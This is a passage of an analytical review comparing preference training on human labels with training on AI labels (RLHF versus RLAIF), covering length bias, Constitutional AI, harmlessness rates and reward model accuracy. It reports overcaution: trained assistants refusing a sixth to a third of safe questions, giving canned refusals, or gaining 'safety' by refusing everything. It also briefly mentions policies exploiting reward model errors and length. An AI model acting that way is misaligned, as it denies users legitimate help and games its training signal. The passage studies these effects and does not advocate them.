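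Correcting for length may not be justified, because a longer summary can tell the reader more. One that mentions the price of the computer, for example, has to be longer than one that doesn't. Stiennon and colleagues found signs of this when they tried their Reddit-trained policies on news articles. Their best policy wrote summaries of about 175 characters, and each extra 100 characters went with a rating 0.87 points higher on a seven-point scale. For the human-written summaries, which averaged 314 characters, the same increase went with only 0.14 points. Extra length seems to help most when a summary is too short to cover the story. The correction therefore removes some real improvement if the raters in Google's study were rewarding coverage, but the raw figures overstate the gain if they were impressed by length itself. The true gain on summaries probably lies between the corrected and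 raw figures.

Lee and colleagues call their correction imperfect and suggest that training all policies to write responses of similar length would be more principled. That may be hard. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried penalising length while training 7-billion-parameter Llama models with reinforcement learning. On two of their three datasets, the reward did not rise during training. On the third, the penalty cut the average response from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with the normally trained one.

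Their other experiments raise a more serious problem with treating a tie as evidence about labels. They replaced the learned reward model with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. The table shows how often each policy beat the SFT model according to a panel of simulated human judges built on OpenAI's models.

| Dataset | Source of the preference labels | Learned reward | Length-only reward |
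|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (answers to general questions) | People | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (answers to technical questions) | Votes on a website | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | Generated automatically | 63% | 64% |

Two reward models that shared only a preference for longer responses could therefore produce policies with similar win rates. Correcting for length afterwards might not reveal this. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight responses from the SFT model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these responses were longer than those of the policy trained on length alone. Training for length had evidently changed the responses in other ways that the judges liked.

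The tie on summaries is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the policies learned as much from AI labels as from human labels. But these experiments do not show that Google's reward models learned only length. They used models as judges, and their tasks and base models differed from Google's. On Stack, more than half of the gain in the learned reward remained when the researchers compared responses of similar length. Google's result on helpful dialogue is also harder to explain by length, since correcting for length barely changed it.

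### A labeller as small as the policy

In the main test, the labeller was much larger than the policy, so RLAIF may have worked by passing on the judgement of a more capable model. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summarisation experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the labeller. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when PaLM 2 L gave the labels. After length correction, both figures were 59%.

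This is surprising, because PaLM 2 XS agreed with human labels 15 percentage points less often than PaLM 2 L. Position bias may explain part of that gap, and the reward model may have averaged those errors out. Win rates against the SFT model may also depend little on label quality, as the experiments with length-only rewards suggest.

Google's one direct test of label quality suggests, by contrast, that better labels produce a better policy. The researchers trained two policies on labels from PaLM 2 L, using prompts that had given 76.1% and 78.0% agreement with people. Raters preferred the policy trained on the better labels 59% of the time, or 55% after length correction. It would be odd if two points of agreement mattered this much when 15 points made almost no difference. Chance differences between training runs or groups of raters could explain the mismatch, and Lee and colleagues caution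 that comparing two policies cannot settle the question.

They also say that the experiment with the small labeller is not strictly self-improvement, in which a model gets better using only its own judgements. The labeller and the policy were the same size, but the labeller had instruction tuning, while the policy started from a version of PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. In addition, the labelled summaries came from OpenAI's models and Reddit users, not from the policy.

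Some of those OpenAI models had already learned from human labels. In the TL;DR data that Stiennon and colleagues published, about 24,000 of the roughly 65,000 pairs include at least one summary from a policy that OpenAI had optimised against a reward model trained on human preferences. So even when PaLM 2 XS supplied new labels, human preferences had already influenced the quality of some summaries in the training data. The same is true for the main RLAIF policy. A developer starting a new task with no human labels would have to find good and varied responses elsewhere.

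### Invented facts and clumsy sentences

Lee and colleagues read the summaries themselves and noticed two differences between the policies. One was that the RLHF policy sometimes made up facts where the RLAIF policy did not. In one post, a writer with anxiety suspects a heart problem, but their parents won't allow a check-up on the family's medical insurance. Both summaries cover this, but the RLHF summary adds that the writer is 20 years old, which the post doesn't mention or imply.

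The RLAIF policy sometimes wrote less fluently than the RLHF policy. For example, its summary of a post about a flirtatious boyfriend joins three complete sentences with commas, while the RLHF summary is grammatical.

The labels could have caused these differences. A human labeller who skims the post may miss a plausible made-up detail but will still notice bad grammar, whereas a model told to check accuracy might do the reverse. But Lee and colleagues report no counts of either fault and leave a systematic check to future work, so the differences may not hold beyond the examples they show.

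### Choices that could have tilted the result

On summaries, the reward model for AI labels started from the SFT model, while the one for human labels started from PaLM 2 XS without the training on Reddit summaries. Lee and colleagues explain that the human-label model was less accurate on held-out human labels when it started from the SFT model. Its accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points, while the AI-label model gained 1.2 points from starting there. Each method therefore used its better starting model, and RLAIF benefited slightly more.

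The SFT model may also have been a better starting point for the reward model in a way that accuracy on old pairs does not measure, because it had already learned to write the kind of summary that the reward model would later score. If so, this too would favour RLAIF. But it is unlikely to explain the tie, since the policies also tied on dialogue, where both reward models started from the same instruction-tuned model.

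The way the researchers chose the final policies raises a concern that is harder to dismiss. Reinforcement learning produces a series of checkpoints, and the last one may have begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For each policy, the researchers took four checkpoints with high rewards and had an off-the-shelf language model compare each checkpoint's summaries with the SFT model's. They also read about a dozen examples and chose the checkpoint with the best combination of win rate and apparent quality.

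This selection put some AI feedback into the RLHF policy. If the judging model's preferences were close to people's, they probably helped RLHF more than RLAIF, because the RLAIF reward model had already learned from a similar source. If the judge's preferences were unusual, they would have moved the RLHF policy towards them and away from what people want. In both cases, the selection would tend to make the two policies more alike and could have hidden a real difference. The effect is probably modest, since the judge could choose only among four checkpoints that the human-label reward model already rated highly. Using human judgements to choose the RLHF checkpoint would have been cleaner, but would have required another round of rating.

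Both policies also tended to end their summaries with unnecessary full stops or spaces, possibly because the reward models scored such endings higher. The researchers removed these before the evaluation so that raters could focus on the content. This probably raised both policies' win rates against the SFT model, because it hid a defect that reinforcement learning had introduced. It would also have favoured whichever policy had the worse defect. A developer could clean up the text just as easily, so the removal matters less for whether AI labels can replace human ones in practice than for judging what the reward models had learned.

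Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, which infers people's preferences from votes on Reddit comments. They dropped it because neither RLHF nor RLAIF improved meaningfully on the SFT model after length correction. Leaving it out doesn't favour either method, since a tie between two policies that had learned nothing useful would be little evidence of whether AI labels can replace human ones. But leaving it out makes reinforcement learning look more dependable than it was, because the main results cover only the three tasks on which it worked.

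The first version of the paper, from September 2023, covered only summarisation. It reported the same win rates of 71%, 73% and 50%, and concluded from them that RLAIF could reach human-level performance. The version published in 2024 added helpful and harmless dialogue, the experiment with the small labeller and a method that needs no reward model. The original claim of parity was therefore based on summarisation alone, where length accounted for more than half of the measured gain. Helpful dialogue supports the claim better, because both policies kept most of their advantage after the correction for length and still tied.

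## Harmless dialogue: Constitutional AI and Google's comparison

Researchers first used AI labels to make assistants harmless. Anthropic's earlier assistants, trained on human labels from Bai and colleagues, often refused to discuss controversial subjects. After one objectionable message, they could keep giving canned refusals for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Anthropic's researchers tried to train an assistant, without any human labels for harmlessness, to decline harmful requests and explain why.

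### Labels from written principles

The method starts by having a model revise its own answers. The researchers took an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The assistant answered each prompt, then went through four rounds of criticising its answer against a written principle and rewriting it. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it first recommended an app, but its revision called the idea an invasion of privacy and warned of legal trouble. The researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

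This self-revision model wrote two new responses to each provocative prompt, and a separate pre-trained model, the labeller, chose between them. The labeller's input contained the conversation, the responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles picked at random. One principle was to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Another was to avoid responses that are too preachy. The researchers turned the labeller's probabilities for "A" and "B" into soft labels, as Google later did.

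Soft labels gave much better results than labels rounded to 0 or 1. When the researchers asked the labeller to reason first, the reasoning usually named a winner and pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, so they limited every label to between 0.4 and 0.6. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a score gap of 4.6 for a label of 0.99, but at 0.41 for a label of 0.6. Without the limit, policies learned to give more extreme responses. The labeller in this version was itself an assistant trained with RLHF for helpfulness, so its harmlessness labels still depended partly on human preference labels.

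The labels for helpfulness stayed human. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness.

### Anthropic's comparison with human labels

Anthropic compared this assistant with one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, spread over 24 versions of the models. The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. A model that is Δ points ahead of another should win a share of comparisons equal to

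$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%. The graphs of these scores show that the assistant trained on AI labels was significantly more harmless than the one trained on human labels, and less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. When the labeller reasoned before choosing, the resulting assistant seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

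These results support the method as a whole, but they don't isolate the contribution of the AI labels. The policy trained on AI labels started reinforcement learning from the self-revision model, while the one trained on human labels started from a pre-trained model. Self-revision alone produced a model that was less harmless than the assistant trained on human labels, so reinforcement learning with AI labels must have added something, but how much it would have added starting from a pre-trained model is unknown. The AI labels also compared newer responses, written by the self-revision model, and were about four times as numerous as the human labels in Anthropic's published harmlessness data.

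The instructions also differed. The labeller had 16 principles, whereas the crowdworkers who supplied the human labels had been asked only which reply was more harmful. By the final test, Anthropic had also changed its standard, telling raters to prefer a reply that engaged with the question over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The researchers acknowledge that the older human labels had probably rewarded evasiveness, so the assistant trained on them lost comparisons for being evasive.

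One of the paper's examples shows the difference. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the assistant trained on human labels apologised and said it was unable to respond. The one trained on AI labels recommended any career she was passionate about and listed several fields. A crowdworker who is asked only which reply is more harmful has no reason to rate the refusal lower.

### Google's result

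Lee and colleagues point out that Anthropic had not directly compared human and AI feedback. They did so using the same design as for helpful dialogue, except that they measured harmless rates instead of win rates. Many responses were equally safe and therefore hard to rank, so raters judged each one separately as harmless or harmful.

| Policy | Harmless rate | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 64% | 64% |
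| RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

RLAIF's lead over both other policies was statistically significant. RLAIF gave harmful responses half as often as RLHF, 12% of the time compared with 24%. Correcting for length by estimating each rate at the SFT model's average response length changes the results little.

The prompt used to produce these labels asks for the *most harmful* response and contains two worked examples. In one, a user asks how to embezzle money. The first response says "that's not how it works" and asks the user to explain, while the second describes how to falsify a company's accounts. The example correctly marks the second as more harmful, but the first is a confused non-answer. The other example is about installing ransomware on someone's computer. One response suggests a way to take control of the machine, and the other offers information about ransomware. Neither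 example includes a response that declines and explains why.

### Why AI labels may have done better

The AI labels matched the human ones on about 72% of pairs. Unless the gap between the policies is due to chance, it must therefore come from the remaining pairs or from the AI labels being soft.

The human labels may have been less consistent than those from PaLM 2 L, which applied one set of instructions throughout. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the HH dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that crowdworkers applied their own ideas of harm, which varied widely. Some asked the model about violent crimes, while others asked what it would write in alphabet soup. Bai and colleagues also tried an early version of the task in which workers had to provoke harmful replies but choose the least harmful one, and the confusion often led to errors. Random errors largely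 average out over 42,000 pairs, but conflicting standards leave the reward model without a clear rule to learn. Google could have tested this explanation by having carefully trained people relabel the pairs on which PaLM 2 L and the crowdworkers disagreed.

Many of the pairs also contained no good response. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 conversations in which crowdworkers had preferred the final reply as more harmless, and judged 43.7% of them harmful. The crowdworkers had chosen the less bad of two bad replies. This alone cannot explain Google's result, because the AI labeller judged the same pairs. Soft labels may have helped, though. If both replies explain how to steal, a soft label such as 0.55 can show that they are almost equally bad, which a human label cannot. Anthropic's success with soft labels supports this explanation. If so, Google's result owes more to the form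 of the labels than to the labeller's judgement. Google could have tested this by training another policy on AI labels rounded to 0 or 1.

A less favourable possibility is that PaLM 2 L preferred refusals and non-answers more than the crowdworkers did. The human labels already favoured such replies. In the audit, 44.5% of the preferred replies were harmless only because the model had failed to answer, for instance by repeating the question or writing nonsense. Just 11.8% declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Training on labels that favoured non-answers even more consistently would produce a policy that avoids answering, and raters would call its responses harmless.

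The length correction is weak evidence against the most extreme version of this explanation, in which the trained policies mostly gave one-line refusals. The correction raised both policies' harmless rates, which would happen if they wrote longer responses than the SFT model and raters found more to object to in longer responses. Policies that mostly gave one-line refusals would probably have written less. But other combinations of length and harm could produce the same correction.

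### What a harmless rate leaves out

A policy that refused every request would have a harmless rate of 100%. Google trained its harmless policies separately from its helpful ones, using reward models trained only on harmlessness labels. The KL penalty discouraged large changes in behaviour, but nothing in the reward favoured useful answers. Lee and colleagues do not report how helpful these policies were or how often they refused. The rise from 76% to 88% could therefore reflect better judgement, more refusals or both.

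Bai and colleagues had already encountered this problem. Some of their early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that refusal is easy to learn because the model only has to recognise a harmful request, and that refusing probably earns a very good harmlessness score. Better responses were hard to learn from their data because crowdworkers continued each conversation from the more harmful reply, so after the first turn the model rarely encountered a thoughtful response to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

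Chehbouni and colleagues measured how the human harmlessness labels affect refusals. They trained three older models with DPO, once on the helpful half of HH and once on the full dataset. They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of unsafe questions and safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

| Base model | Safe questions refused: helpful half | Safe questions refused: full HH | Unsafe questions refused: helpful half | Unsafe questions refused: full HH |
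|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

Harmlessness training made all three models refuse more unsafe questions, but it also made them refuse between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. The GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. The researchers counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so the totals include some confused replies in which the models, as they had learned to do, apologised for not understanding. These small, old models may also overfit to particular words more than PaLM 2 XS did. Still, the results show that a policy trained on human harmlessness labels can gain much of its safety by refusing indiscriminately. The experiment did not test AI labels, so it cannot show whether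 they would have made the problem better or worse.

### Tests that also count refusals

A fair test would train two policies on the same pairs, one with human labels and the other with model labels, and give both labellers the same written instructions. It would then measure how often each policy produces harmful content, how useful its responses are and how often it refuses benign requests, especially those that sound dangerous.

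People can judge safety and usefulness together. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI had reviewers rate policies on safety, helpfulness and the overall balance between the two. A policy trained to give the most helpful response that is still safe scored 0.90 on safety, and one trained to refuse scored 0.87. The reviewers also found the first policy much more helpful, a difference that a harmless rate would not have measured. The experiment compared training goals, not human and AI labels.

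An earlier OpenAI study, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), comes closer. It compared human safety labels with grades from a language model, and counted both unsafe responses and refusals of benign requests. The human labellers knew OpenAI's policy well and had spent months labelling similar prompts. They rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal response.

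For the AI version, the researchers broke the same policy down into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a response. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c),$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $c$ the response, $R_{\text{rm}}$ the score from a reward model trained on human helpfulness labels, and $\phi_i$ mainly the grader's probabilities. The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ to synthetic examples so that, for a harmful request, a polite refusal scores higher than a judgmental one, and both score higher than the content the user asked for.

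Members of the research team then judged the policies' responses without knowing which policy had produced each one. The prompts included 283 that a model should answer and 70 that it should refuse.

| Source of safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Benign requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
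| Rules and AI grader | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

On safety alone, human labels did better than AI grades, the opposite of Google's result. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 99.8% of responses from the policy trained on human labels contained no unsafe content, compared with 96.0% for the policy trained with rules and 69.3% without safety training. But the policy trained on human labels refused 15% of benign requests, compared with 3% for the policy trained with rules. The policy trained with rules scored higher on F1, the harmonic mean of the safety and usefulness rates, because F1 gives the two equal weight. A developer who worries more about harmful answers might prefer human labels.

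The first policy that Mu and colleagues trained on human labels refused every benign request in their evaluation and had a "perfect" safety score. The cause was the choice of responses to label. Only a third of the benign prompts had a bad refusal among their responses, so the safety data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to make the policy refuse too often. The researchers replaced one response to each benign prompt with a refusal from a hand-written list, and the policy in the table comes from this corrected dataset. Using a language model to label the original responses would probably have led to a similar fault, since those responses included too few bad refusals of benign requests.

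In Mu and colleagues' experiments, larger graders also led to fewer refusals of benign requests, while safety stayed about constant. A test of harmlessness alone would have shown almost no difference between the small and large graders.

Even this study does not isolate the effect of the label source. The grader's judgements went straight into the reward during reinforcement learning, while the human ratings first trained a reward model. The supervised fine-tuning data also differed. The policy trained with rules learned from synthetic ideal responses, and the other policy learned from human-approved ones. Without the synthetic responses, the policy trained with rules refused more benign requests. The researchers also tuned the grader's prompts on 518 responses they had labelled themselves.

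In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) used written rules to produce preference labels. Llama 3.3 70B records facts about each prompt and response, such as the topic, whether the user asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight fixed rules turn these facts into a verdict, and the response with the better verdict becomes the preferred one. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

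Lyu and Rahmani trained a policy with DPO on 465 such pairs, repeating the training five times. On average, refusals of benign prompts that resemble unsafe ones fell from 45.2% to 40.8%, but refusals of toxic prompts also fell slightly, from 86.1% to 85.0%. The comparisons were with other AI labels, so they don't show whether people applying the same rules would have produced a better policy. People might at least have labeled the hardest cases. On 200 prompts that people had also annotated, the model failed to produce usable output for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. Such failures produce no preference label, so the policy gets less training on those requests.

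## Reward models trained on AI labels and on human labels

In most of the experiments so far, preference labels affect the policy only through the reward model. Lee and colleagues found that reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less well than those trained on human labels on all three tasks. The resulting policies still tied with RLHF on two tasks and beat it on the third.

### Learning from a label of 0.6

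A soft label changes what the reward model learns from a pair. Let Δ be summary B's score minus summary A's, and let q be the probability that the labeller gives to B. The cross-entropy loss on the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,q\,\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(1-q)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

A human label for B sets q to 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

In the beach example, the soft label was 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. If the reward model currently scores B at 1.2 and A at 0.4, then Δ is 0.8 and σ(Δ) is 0.69. The loss is −(0.6 log 0.69 + 0.4 log 0.31), or 0.691. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − q, which is +0.09, so training narrows the gap between the scores until it reaches 0.41, where the loss is at its minimum of 0.673. With a human label for B, the slope at the same scores would be −0.31, and training would widen the gap.

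Soft labels also reduce the harm from mistakes made with low confidence. Suppose B is better, but the labeller gives it a probability of only 0.45. At the same scores, the slope is 0.24, compared with 0.69 if a person had picked A.

The minimum loss is above zero because the label is uncertain. The loss is the sum of the label's entropy, 0.673 here, and the KL divergence between the labeller's probabilities and the reward model's. Only the divergence depends on the reward model, so training makes the reward model match the labeller's probabilities as closely as it can. Lee and colleagues point out that this is a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs.

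Distillation makes it practical to use a large labeller. PaLM 2 L judged each pair only twice, once in each order. During reinforcement learning on summaries, the much smaller reward model scored eight new summaries for each of about 117,000 posts.

A distilled reward model inherits its labeller's consistent biases, but it can avoid some of the labeller's other mistakes. PaLM 2 XS, the small labeller with a strong position bias, matched human labels on 62.7% of summary pairs. The reward model trained on its labels reached 66.4% on held-out pairs. The improvement is uncertain because these figures come from different pairs, but there is good reason to expect one, since the reward model scores each summary alone and so cannot learn to prefer whichever comes second.

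### Accuracy on held-out human labels

The table compares the two kinds of reward model on human-labelled pairs that neither was trained on. The last column gives the AI labeller's agreement with human labels on a different sample.

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | Gap | AI labeller's own agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 5.1 | 78.0% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 8.2 | 69.1% |
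| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 2.4 | 72.1% |

On all three tasks, the reward model trained on AI labels was slightly less accurate than the language model that labelled its training data. On helpful dialogue, it could hardly have come close to 76%, because its training labels matched human labels only 69% of the time. The smallest gap, on harmless dialogue, may be partly due to chance, since each dialogue test set had about 2,000 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about one percentage point.

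The test favours the reward model trained on human labels, because its training labels and the test labels came from the same people working under the same instructions. Lee and colleagues call the pattern natural for this reason. If the crowdworkers tended to prefer a chatty tone, a reward model trained on their choices would learn that preference and be more accurate on the test than one that ignored tone, even if most other people didn't care about tone.

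The helpfulness figures suggest that this happened. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of pairs. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 new participants judged pairs from the HH dataset and matched the existing labels 56% of the time. Google's reward model matched the helpfulness labels 76% of the time. It had probably learned what this group of crowdworkers liked, since a small reward model is unlikely to judge helpfulness better than Anthropic's researchers. An off-the-shelf labeller had no way to learn those preferences.

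Random mistakes in the test labels, by contrast, make the gap look smaller. If each test label gives the consensus answer 85% of the time, a measured gap of 5.1 points means the two reward models differ by 5.1/0.7, or 7.3, points in how often they give the consensus answer. We therefore can't tell from the table how much worse the AI-trained reward models were. Google could have found out by giving a new group of people written instructions and asking them to label some of the held-out pairs.

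### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

The labels used for testing can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was also a poor guide among reward models trained only on AI labels. Google trained four kinds of reward model for summaries. The table shows how often the resulting policies beat the SFT model.

| Source of labels | Labeller agreement | Reward model accuracy | Win rate against SFT | Length-corrected |
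|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 L, basic prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

Reward model accuracy varies by 13 points, but the length-corrected win rates are almost identical. The policies were rated in several sessions, and repeated ratings of the same comparison differed by up to six points, which could hide small effects of accuracy.

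The two middle rows are from Google's sensitivity test, in which the more accurate reward model produced the worse policy. The detailed prompt's labels agreed with people slightly more often than the basic prompt's, but the reward model trained on them was 3.7 points less accurate. Raters still preferred the detailed prompt's policy to the basic prompt's 59% of the time. When they compared each policy with the SFT model in the same experiment, the detailed prompt's policy won 67% of the time and the basic prompt's 63%.

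It is unclear why the better labels gave a less accurate reward model. One possibility is that reasoning made the labels more extreme, as it did in Anthropic's experiments. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with a much newer labeller, Qwen 3 235B, which scored responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities. When the model reasoned before scoring, it put all its probability on a single score for every quality of both responses in 88% of pairs. Reasoning also lowered its agreement with the dataset's existing preferences from 76.7% to 73.5%.

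More extreme labels could also explain why the policy was better. Training on them makes the reward model separate scores more widely, which makes the KL penalty smaller relative to the reward. Google used the same β for both policies, so the one trained on the detailed prompt's labels may have moved further from the SFT model. If so, the sensitivity test measured the strength of optimisation as well as the quality of the labels. Each policy was also trained only once. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy is related to a reward model's usefulness but may not reflect it well, and that the real test is to train a policy and have people judge it.

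### Accuracy matters up to a point

A larger experiment found the same weak relationship. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, exact instruction following, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. On most prompts, the reward model must score the one good response above three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The labels depend mainly on whether a response is correct, which the researchers checked using programs, language models and their own inspection. A model therefore doesn't score higher for having learned the tastes of one group of crowdworkers.

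Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Every policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with similar prompts in both stages | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
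| Three built on Tulu, deliberately made poor | 42.0 / 21.9 / 6.1 | 56.4 / 54.2 / 38.0 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

A reward model has to score above chance to improve the policy. The one that scored 21.9, close to chance, left the policy about where it started, and the one that scored 6.1 made it much worse. But among the nine models in the first row, a 19-point gap in benchmark score barely affected the policy. The lowest-scoring model produced a policy that averaged 60.2, and the highest-scoring model one that averaged 59.8. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues found much the same in 2024.

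Google's results fit this pattern. A reward model that ranks about two thirds of pairs correctly may reward the broad improvements that a lightly optimised policy can make, such as covering more of the post. A more accurate model may gain its accuracy on finer distinctions that have little effect on the policy. If so, the tie between RLHF and RLAIF shows only that AI labels were good enough for the amount of training Google did.

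Accuracy mattered more when the reward model only chose among finished responses. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt and had each of 113 reward models select the one it scored highest (best-of-N sampling). The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the responses they selected was 0.87. A developer who plans to use AI labels to train a reward model for best-of-N sampling therefore has more reason to worry about a five-point loss of accuracy.

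The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, shown in the last row of the table, scored highest on the benchmark but barely improved the policy. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a pre-trained model and differ only in later training, so even a modest mismatch between reward model and policy seems to matter. This makes it more plausible that RLAIF gained from the unequal starting points in Google's summarisation experiment, where only the reward model for AI labels started from the same SFT model as the policy.

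Malik and colleagues also found that reward models score responses slightly higher when they were written by the model the reward model was built on. They collected eight models' responses to 977 prompts and ranked them by score. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked their own family's responses higher than the other reward models did, even when the training labels were the same. Some of a reward model's preferences therefore come from its starting model, whoever supplied the labels. Both of Google's reward models were versions of PaLM 2 XS, so they probably shared such preferences, which would have made the RLHF and RLAIF policies more alike.

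A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good training labels. Melikidze and colleagues considered using a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as their labeller. It scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the prompted Qwen model they eventually used, but in early experiments, policies trained on Skywork-Reward-V2's labels were significantly worse. They give no figures for this, so the size of the difference is unknown.

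They also report figures from a comparison of several ways of choosing two responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. They used each set of pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. One method, DeltaQwen, needs no labels because it pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and always treats the larger model's response as better.

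| Method of choosing pairs | Policy's gain over the base model | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | +13.7 points | +10.0 points |
| Random pairs, labelled by Qwen 3 235B | +4.6 points | +27.8 points |

DeltaQwen produced the best policy of any method tested but the worst reward model. This makes sense because copying a strong model's habits can improve a policy, but a reward model that has learned only to tell a strong model's writing from a weak one's can't judge between two answers of similar quality. Much of the policy's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which a language model judges, and the advantage disappeared with two alternatives to DPO. Still, a developer can't assume that the labels that train the most accurate reward model will also train the best policy.

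### Simulated and human labels for the same responses

Google's policies tied, but an earlier, smaller experiment found an advantage for human labels. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) set out to build a cheap imitation of human labellers so that researchers could test training methods without paying for human labels each time. They also trained policies on human labels and on AI labels, both for responses from the same model.

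The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The resulting model then wrote pairs of responses to 10,000 new instructions, such as to explain the causes of the Great Depression. The human labels came from 16 Mechanical Turk workers, chosen from 34 candidates because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. Labelling all the pairs cost about $3,000.

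The researchers made two kinds of AI label. For one, GPT-4 judged every pair with a single prompt. For the other, 13 simulated annotators used different OpenAI models, prompt formats and worked examples to imitate a varied crowd. The researchers then reversed 25% of the crowd's labels at random, because people contradict each other and themselves.

Without the reversed labels, the simulated crowd matched the majority of three human workers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a single human worker and 68% for the best GPT-4 prompt. By this measure, AI labels were about as good as those of one more worker.

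Dubois and colleagues used PPO to train policies on each kind of label. Human workers then compared the policies' responses to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

| Policy | Win rate against Davinci003, judged by people |
|---|---|
| PPO with human labels | 55% |
| PPO with GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| SFT model | 44% |
| PPO with the noisy simulated crowd | 43% |

GPT-4's labels gave a little over half the improvement that human labels did. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the five-point difference between the top two policies is about twice its own standard error. This suggests a real difference, but one training run with each kind of label isn't enough to confirm it.

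The comparison also has the same bias as the accuracy test. The same small pool of workers supplied the human labels and judged the final policies, so a policy that had learned their tastes, including a preference for longer answers, would have had an advantage. Google's raters were presumably different people from the labellers whom OpenAI and Anthropic had hired years earlier. This difference may partly explain why human labels won in AlpacaFarm but only tied in Google's study. Which test is better depends on the aim, since a developer who wants to please a known group of users should want a policy that learns that group's tastes.

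The policy trained on the noisy crowd's labels also shows that AI judges can be misleading. Simulated annotators like those that labelled its training data preferred its output to Davinci003's in 47% of comparisons, up from 37% for the SFT model. Human judges saw no improvement over the SFT model.

Comparisons between public datasets are harder to interpret. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) trained the same two SFT models with DPO on several such datasets, including HelpSteer, which people rated, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. It averaged the results over 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and other skills.

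| Base model | SFT | HelpSteer (human ratings) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.6 | 57.0 | 58.4 |

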